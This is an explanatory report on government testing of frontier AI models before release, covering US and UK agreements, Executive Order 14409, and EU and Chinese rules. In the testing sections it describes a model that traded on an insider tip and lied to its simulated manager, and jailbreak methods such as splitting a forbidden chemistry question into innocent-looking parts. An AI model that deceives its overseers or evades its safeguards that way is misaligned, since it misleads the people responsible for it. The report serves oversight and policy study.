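# Government Testing of AI Models Before Release: What the Agreements With Developers Say and Whether They Change Release Decisions

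## What government testing before release is, and what would count as an effect

In government pre-deployment testing, a public body examines a new AI model before its developer releases it. The testing covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two bodies do most of this work: the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The American centre has had three names since 2023, and the most familiar is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

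Both bodies test with the developer's consent, and neither can forbid a release. The developer makes the release decision, which covers whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. A government can also intervene by legal order, but that is a separate power that does not require a test. News reports often confuse testing under an agreement, a company's own choice to hold a model back, and an order from the state. For example, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for early government access to models with strong cyber abilities, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* notes that the framework is voluntary and that the text rules out a mandatory licence.

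### From a trained model to a public release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months of computing. It then trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests, producing a series of slightly different versions. Staff test these versions for usefulness and danger, and engineers build safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Managers then decide on the release. On launch day the company usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and the tests it went through.

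A company can release a model by opening it to everyone through an app, by offering a preview to a small group of chosen users, or by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

Outside testers usually come in near the end of development, when a nearly finished version exists. They test something close to the released model, but the launch date is set and there is little time to act on what they find. Testing earlier would leave more time, but the developer will go on changing the model, so the results may not hold for the released version.

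### How the practice began

The practice goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before, but it is not among the countries in the testing statement. The participants agreed that someone should assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed", and that governments had a growing role in seeing that outsiders do some of the assessing. Developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies as the only judges of safety.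 The move was modest because no company promised in the statement to hand over a particular model, wait for results or act on them.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had spent four months building, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave two main reasons for having a public tester. Most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results, and tests related to national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The paper also said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its founders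 hoped that the information it produced would help companies and governments make better-informed decisions and give early warning of the worst risks.

In February 2024 the new AI Safety Institute had only about two dozen researchers and acknowledged that it could not test every model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It chose which models to test by estimating their risk from the computing power used to train them and how widely their developers were likely to make them available. According to its third progress report, pre-deployment testing had begun by then.

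The American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute and part of NIST, followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements on access to models, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing bodies in 2025. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". This was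 not quite accurate, because a year earlier its researchers had been studying bias by measuring whether a language model gave different career advice to teenagers with richer and poorer parents. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) added that the institute was to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

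In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers, and its evaluations would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and resist what the department considered unnecessary regulation abroad.

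On 29 September 2026, the president signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order is probably why the centre got its third name. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists them in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

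The two bodies now have very unequal resources. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News). According to the same report, CAISI had no permanent leader, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

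### What testers measure

Testers look for dangerous abilities, for weak safeguards and for unwanted behaviour.

Dangerous abilities are those that could help someone do serious harm, above all in cyber-attacks, biology and chemistry. The cheapest way to test for them is a set of questions that a computer can mark. A recent example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the questions private, since a model can do well on a widely circulated test just because the test was in its training data.

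Question sets cover many topics in little depth, so testers use them to decide what to examine more closely. Specialists may then spend days working with the model, or run it as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. The most demanding method is the uplift study, which measures how much further people get with the model than without it. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. FedScoop defines uplift against what a person already knows, whereas the AI Safety Institute compared the model with existing tools such as internet search, which is a harder standard for a model to beat. Some early work had no comparison group. In 2023, the institute and the security firm Trail of Bits relied on expert judgement to assess whether language models help novices mount cyber-attacks. The method is still unsettled, and NIST has a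 draft guide to measuring uplift open for comment until February 2027.

In tests of safeguards, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to give help it is meant to refuse. They may reword a request, hide it inside a harmless one, or use more elaborate tricks called jailbreaks. They record whether each attack works and how much skill and time it takes. In its 2023 work with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that basic prompting immediately broke the safeguards of the models it tried. Its more sophisticated attacks took only a couple of hours.

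Unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving a user or evading control, is what a model does without any attacker. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, gave an early demonstration. It put a model in charge of a simulated share portfolio, made it aware that insider trading is illegal, and then gave it an inside tip while the company seemed close to bankruptcy. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its simulated manager. The institute warned that a single staged case does not show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

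For some of this work, testers need a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about making a toxin. Testers learn from this that the safeguards mostly work, but almost nothing about whether the model could answer the questions correctly. If it could, one good jailbreak would be enough to get the answers, so the developer would need much stronger protection than if it couldn't. With the reduced-safeguard version, testers can ask all 100 questions and count the correct answers. They still need the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards work.

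Even with both versions of a model, a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because testers who fail to draw out an ability may not have tried the right approach. The British founding paper's term for this problem is the "evaluation-capability gap".

### What could change in a release

A test can leave a release untouched or stop it altogether. The possible effects, from weakest to strongest, are these:

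| Effect | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | The developer releases the model as planned, and nobody's view of its risks changes. |
| Information only | The release goes ahead as planned, but the developer, the government or the public knows something new about the model. |
| Changed safeguards | The model reaches the same users on the same day, with a new filter, further refusal training or closer monitoring. |
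| Narrower access | Fewer people get the model, as in a limited preview, or the developer withholds a feature or the weights. |
| Delay | The launch date moves. |
| Cancellation or reversal | The developer drops the release, or withdraws a model that is already out. |

The order reflects how far the release departs from the developer's plan and, roughly, how much the developer gives up. It does not rank gains in safety, since a repaired filter may prevent more harm than a month's delay in which nobody repairs anything. An unchanged release does not mean that testing failed, because a competent test of a harmless model should change nothing. But a developer's willingness to make changes that require little sacrifice is weak evidence that it would make those that require more. A company that gladly adjusts a filter in an afternoon might still refuse to delay a launch when a competitor is about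 to release.

### Showing that testing was the cause

A change that comes after a test need not have come from it. Four things have to be true before the credit can go to the testers:

1. The testers had access before the developer made the decision in question.
2. Their findings reached the developer in time to act on them.
3. Something documented changed: a safeguard, the group of users, the date or the release itself.
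4. No other cause explains the change as well.

A company may make different release decisions at different times before launch. For example, it may set the launch day in April, choose the first users in May and settle the final filter settings the evening before launch. Testers who arrive in late May, after the first two decisions, can influence only the filters.

Ruling out other causes is the hardest part. Developers run their own tests and hire private firms to run more, and any of these may find the same weakness. A launch may also slip because computing power is short, or officials may step in for other reasons. In the summer of 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, but it traced the decision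 to a contest among presidential advisers and found that the evaluations had little influence. The decision was also a government order, not a developer's response to a test.

These conditions will miss some real effects. A developer that expects government experts to attack its filters may strengthen them beforehand, so the testers find little and nothing visible changes. The only evidence would be in the company's internal planning, which outsiders rarely see.

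A hypothetical case shows how the conditions work. A developer plans to launch a model on 15 June and gives a government institute access on 1 June. On 10 June, the institute reports that users can get past the chemistry filter by splitting a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones. The developer changes the filter on 12 June and launches on schedule. Its system card describes the weakness, the change and the institute's part in both.

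The institute had access before the filter was final, its report left the developer five days to act, and the system card documents a change that exactly matches the finding. This is good evidence that government testing changed a safeguard, provided the developer's own staff had not already found the weakness. If an internal team had reported the same trick on 5 June, the change would no longer be good evidence, because the developer would probably have fixed the filter anyway. System cards seldom give enough detail to show whether the developer already knew.

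Even the favourable version proves little about the rest of the release decision. The record does not show whether the launch went ahead on time because the repair removed any reason to wait or because the company would have kept to the date whatever the institute found. It also does not show that the new filter works, unless someone attacked it again between 12 and 15 June, or whether the institute would have found a second weakness with another two weeks.

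## What the American agreements provide

A few documents determine how long American testers get with a new model and what a developer must do about their findings. The government has published only one of them in full.

| Document | Date | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | An announcement |
| Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | An announcement, which the Commerce Department later took off its website |
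| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | The full text |
| Benchmark and threshold under the order | Due by 1 August 2026 | Nothing, because they are classified |
| Voluntary framework under the order | Finished by 1 August 2026 | Press accounts from unnamed sources |

### The 2024 memoranda

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute in August 2024. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, and courts usually cannot enforce it. According to NIST, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. NIST did not define "major", so outsiders cannot tell whether the term covers a smaller model or an upgrade of an old one. NIST also did not say how long before release access would start.

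Access after release lets testers examine the version people use and check whether a fix worked. It comes too late to affect the release decision, though it could lead a company to tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model.

The institute and the companies also agreed to research together how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST mentioned no promise by the companies to follow the advice. The US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later noted that the agreements also did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer.

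### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more developers. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, a policy programme from 2025. A spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST did not list what had changed. The two announcements name five developers, but not Meta or Amazon Web Services, although both backed the Bletchley Park statement on testing.

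NIST says the agreements "enable" the government to evaluate models before they are publicly available and to assess them afterwards. This is weaker than a promise to submit every model. Rozen went further than NIST's announcement, writing for Reuters that the companies "would hand over" new models before deploying them. NIST also reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, so this figure is not a count of pre-release tests alone.

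NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. The announcement describes this practice but does not require it, so a company could supply only the ordinary version, with its refusals intact, and still comply with every announced term.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are premises and computer systems approved by the government for secret material. Testers there can use secret knowledge, but a developer's engineers may lack the clearance to read a finding about their own model, which makes the finding harder to act on. CAISI might not run these tests itself, since NIST describes the centre's job as leading "unclassified evaluations" and the announcement does not identify who leads the classified ones.

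Specialists from other agencies may take part in the evaluations. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. CAISI is too small to employ specialists in every field, and its duties include working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST did not say whether the taskforce's feedback goes to the developers or stays within the government.

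Developers decide what to do with the results. In its 2024 announcement, NIST referred to feedback on "potential safety improvements". In 2026, it referred to sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", and added the purpose of giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition in AI. A test can fully serve this added purpose without changing the release.

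The announcement was gone from the department's website six days later. Rozen found on 11 May that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. The reason was unclear, and the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. Removing a web page does not cancel an agreement, and nothing in the Reuters report suggests that the testing had stopped. The matter was still open in August, when Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent Lutnick a letter asking him to justify the removal (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

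### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a second route for government access and put other agencies in charge of it. Under Section 3, the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) and the homeland security secretary had 60 days to build the system. The secretary of war was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks. The three secretaries had to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

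The system has five steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and they set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.
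3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The order provides for testing only of cyber abilities. A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, even though CAISI's duties include biosecurity and chemical weapons. Commerce is not among the officials whom the NSA's director consults on designation, so the department with the testing agreements has no stated part in deciding which models to designate. Developers may not learn much from the process, because the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

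The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 July and to everyone on 15 August, the government's access could begin no earlier than 1 June. The period would end on 1 July, about six weeks before the public release. The order does not cover a developer that releases a model directly to the public.

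Thirty days is also a maximum. The Congressional Research Service correctly identified the release to trusted partners as the end point but described "a window of 30 days", which sounds like a fixed period. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that is suing for the framework's text, wrote in its *Complaint* (2026) that the government would get up to 30 days of "exclusive" access, but the order does not use the word "exclusive".

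The order brings officials closest to a release decision by giving them a part in choosing which partners get a model first. The stated aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Defenders with early access can use a powerful model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer could still decline to take part, or reject the partners that officials suggest.

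Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute a model. Critics nevertheless call the result de facto licensing. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

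Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If an agency kept a model beyond the agreed period or leaked details of it, the developer could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a contract or another law.

### The unpublished framework

The order left most of the practical terms to a voluntary framework, which the White House finished but did not publish. An official announced on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff reviewed the finished text with a larger group of companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. The order makes the benchmark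 classified, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires its publication.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. The risks could include biological and chemical ones, which would make the framework broader than the order's test of cyber abilities.

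The framework excludes open models, those with published weights, and states that it does not restrict them after release. This is a large gap because developers cannot withdraw published weights. The gap may have been hard to avoid in a voluntary scheme, since many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to join.

Under the framework, covered models would stay in high-security environments during the review period, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would review them. At the August meeting, the government reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which leaves developers less time to make changes.

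Companies outside the process also object on commercial grounds. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported critics' warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company that does not know the criteria for trusted partners cannot tell how to become one. The secrecy also affects other governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers could get a model later than American testers, or only once it is released.

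The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy had requested it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with certain exemptions, and had sued four agencies on 1 September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the first release's 132 pages blacked out.

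In the second response, on 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

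The government had to list what it was withholding, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged exchanges within the government. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with what a White House official said in August, when he or she defended the secrecy by saying that unclassified things need not be broadcast to everyone. The third normally protects advice and drafts, but officials had described this document as complete and had gone through it with companies.

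### Who controls the testing

CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director spent much of 2026 competing for control of model testing. In late April, the cyber director's office met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the security risks of advanced models. It was also considering a framework that would put the Pentagon in charge of safety tests for AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The day after the story appeared, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's new agreements and described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The rivalry might explain why the announcement disappeared six days later, but no official has confirmed this.

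Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The order gives the cyber director a formal say in that decision but gives CAISI none. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported a dispute inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports.

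Later that month, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were both holding technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Cairncross also thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI and was in a dispute with its secretary, Scott Bessent. Several offices therefore had an interest in the same model, and its developer had no obvious office to deal with.

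Some Republicans in Congress wanted CAISI to keep its role. Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Budd, 2026). He argued that the NSA has outstanding cyber expertise and that the leading AI companies already trust NIST's experts.

CAISI was in a weak position to defend itself because it kept losing directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026 and left after four days. Khanna wrote in his August letter that many people attributed the departure to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head of CAISI as well, and he still held both jobs in November.

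The centre's small budget is a further weakness. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of legislation to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is about ten times its current budget. Such a law could also make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename or redirect the centre.

The national cyber director's office has shrunk during Trump's second term, and its director, Cairncross, left in November. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, reported that Jay Clayton had become acting director. Clayton was already director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, the president's new AI group. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton would serve only until the Senate confirmed a successor, but in the meantime he held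 three of the posts with the most influence over AI and security.

Control of CAISI was moving towards the White House at the same time. Reuters reported in October that officials from the centre were to move to the White House. In November, two former officials revealed that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

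Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A tester with the president's attention is harder for a company to ignore, but a company that dislikes a finding would also know which officials to ask to change it. Interference is harder to detect when the arrangement is informal, because there may be no record of who saw or changed a finding.

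### Four terms that no public text contains

The unpublished memoranda and the framework may contain stronger terms than the announcements and leaks suggest. But every publicly available American text lacks four terms that would give testing strong influence over release decisions.

As described in NIST's announcements, the agreements give CAISI access to models and a chance to offer feedback, but no power to stop or postpone a release. The order lets the NSA's director designate a model, but designation leads only to voluntary access. An agency that wants to block a release must rely on another law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

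No text sets a minimum testing time either. NIST did not specify a number of days in 2024 or 2026, and the order's 30 days are a maximum. A developer could give the government a model two days before launch and still comply with everything the government has published. Two days might be enough to run a question set, but an uplift study can take weeks.

No public text requires developers to act on what testers find, whether by fixing a weakness, delaying a launch while they fix it, or explaining in writing why they disagree. The closest wording is NIST's "voluntary product improvements". In September 2026, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. By November, his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

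Neither the government nor the developers have to publish results of tests under the agreements. The order classifies the benchmark and calls for nondisclosure rules to protect the models. The closest thing to a duty to publish is in the AI Action Plan, which Khanna quoted in his letter, but it concerns different companies. The plan tells CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate".

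## How arrangements differ in other countries

Britain's arrangements are voluntary, like the American ones, while the European Union and China impose legal duties. EU law requires developers to test their most capable models and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, inspect a model or take it off the market. Chinese law requires a company to pass a security assessment, which mostly concerns the content of the answers, before it opens a chatbot to the public. Most other countries with a testing institute have no frontier developer of their own, and their institutes work mainly on shared testing methods.

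| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding law, with a voluntary code as one way to comply | Binding rules |
| Who tests | CAISI and security agencies | UK AISI | The developer and outside evaluators, and the Commission if it chooses | The company or a firm it hires, then the internet regulator |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release | A report by the time of release, and the model itself on demand | Before public launch |
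| What the state receives | Models, often with reduced safeguards | Models and technical information | Documentation, risk reports and incident reports | An assessment report, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts |
| Publication of results | No duty | Where the institute considers it possible | No duty to publish in full | A list of approved services, without scores |
| Power to stop a release | Only under other laws, such as export controls | None specific to frontier models | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A public service cannot lawfully open without approval |

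### The United Kingdom

The British government published three memoranda of understanding with AI developers in 2025, which are mostly about economic cooperation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, signed them.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, published on 14 February 2025, covers online public services, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. In a paragraph on the AI Security Institute, the department and Anthropic agree to continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. They do not mention access to a model before its release.

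The agreement with OpenAI followed in July. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to improve their understanding of capabilities and risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute and joint work on safeguards, but the text does not require OpenAI to do either.

Google DeepMind promised the most. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, provides for "priority technical access to its frontier models". The company also agreed to exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. The 36-month memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean access before the public, before other governments or only before other researchers.

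All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Under them, the government tests the companies' models while also hoping to use their products and, in OpenAI's case, to attract investment in computing infrastructure. Each memorandum has a clause meant to keep it from affecting future government purchasing. These clauses protect rival bidders, but the government could still find it awkward to publish a harsh test result about a partner. The same ties could also make a company more willing to cooperate, and the memoranda do not show which effect is stronger.

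Britain's AI Security Institute seems to test models under access agreements that are not among the three published memoranda. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) wrote that the institute had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers" and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a further research agreement, which builds on existing work on model testing and covers shared data and joint publications. Its first topics are the effect of AI on the economy and ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Britain has published more memoranda than the United States, but they contain little more detail about the terms of testing. They do not specify how many days the institute gets for testing, whether it receives versions with reduced safeguards,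 or what a company must do with a finding.

Ministers also decide case by case whether to reveal which models the institute has seen. In January 2026, a parliamentarian noted that the institute had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 before release and asked whether it had the same access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, for commercial and security reasons, but that the institute aims to publish results where it can. Five months later, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

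The AI Security Institute has technical staff, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and the ability to distribute more than £15 million in research grants. Its senior staff include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience helps the institute understand how companies build models, but it also means that some of the testers are judging their former employers.

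The institute's budget is growing. Its website gives a figure of £66 million a year, but Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, put the figure at £80 million in December 2026. The two figures may refer to different years. In October 2026, the chancellor announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify how many years the money covers.

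None of this gives the institute a legal right to see a model. The government once planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. That plan aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it might not have required them to hand over models. In July 2026, a research group called for a regulator that could demand access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*.

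A House of Commons committee reached a similar view in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A legal power would matter most in those disagreements, because a company that agrees that a model is unsafe has its own reasons to fix it.

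For now, British ministers can only appeal to developers, because they have no frontier AI law with which to compel them. In October, Narayan told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their effects could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that today's frontier models exceed.

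A developer of such a model has these main duties:

1. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the notice can come well before the model is finished.
2. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and document the results.
3. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks.
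4. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
5. It must protect the model against theft and other security breaches.

The EU's AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds more detail and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

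Under the code, a developer also has to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The evaluator can be a private firm, so a company may comply without any government body testing its model.

The code also requires a report to the AI Office that describes the model, the evaluations and the developer's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. This is close to a written explanation of why a company went ahead, which the American texts do not require. However, the report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or shortly afterward in some cases, so officials may not receive the full reasoning until launch day or later, when they can no longer influence the original release decision.

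These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new powers by article:

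| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require corrective measures |
| 101 | Impose fines |

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model when documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can use outside experts and ask for access through the developer's programming interface or, if necessary, to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

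It is less certain whether the Commission can use these powers before a release. Stan reported that it can evaluate unreleased models, but the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so a developer could dispute an early demand for access. Developers do not have to submit a model and wait for permission. To stop a release, the Commission must decide to act against a particular model and give its reasons.

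The AI Office's first known use of its new powers was to request information from developers of general-purpose models. It sent the formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler, a lawyer, thought they were less simple than that. By early December, there was no publicly known case of the Office taking the much larger step of demanding access to a model or ordering one off the market.

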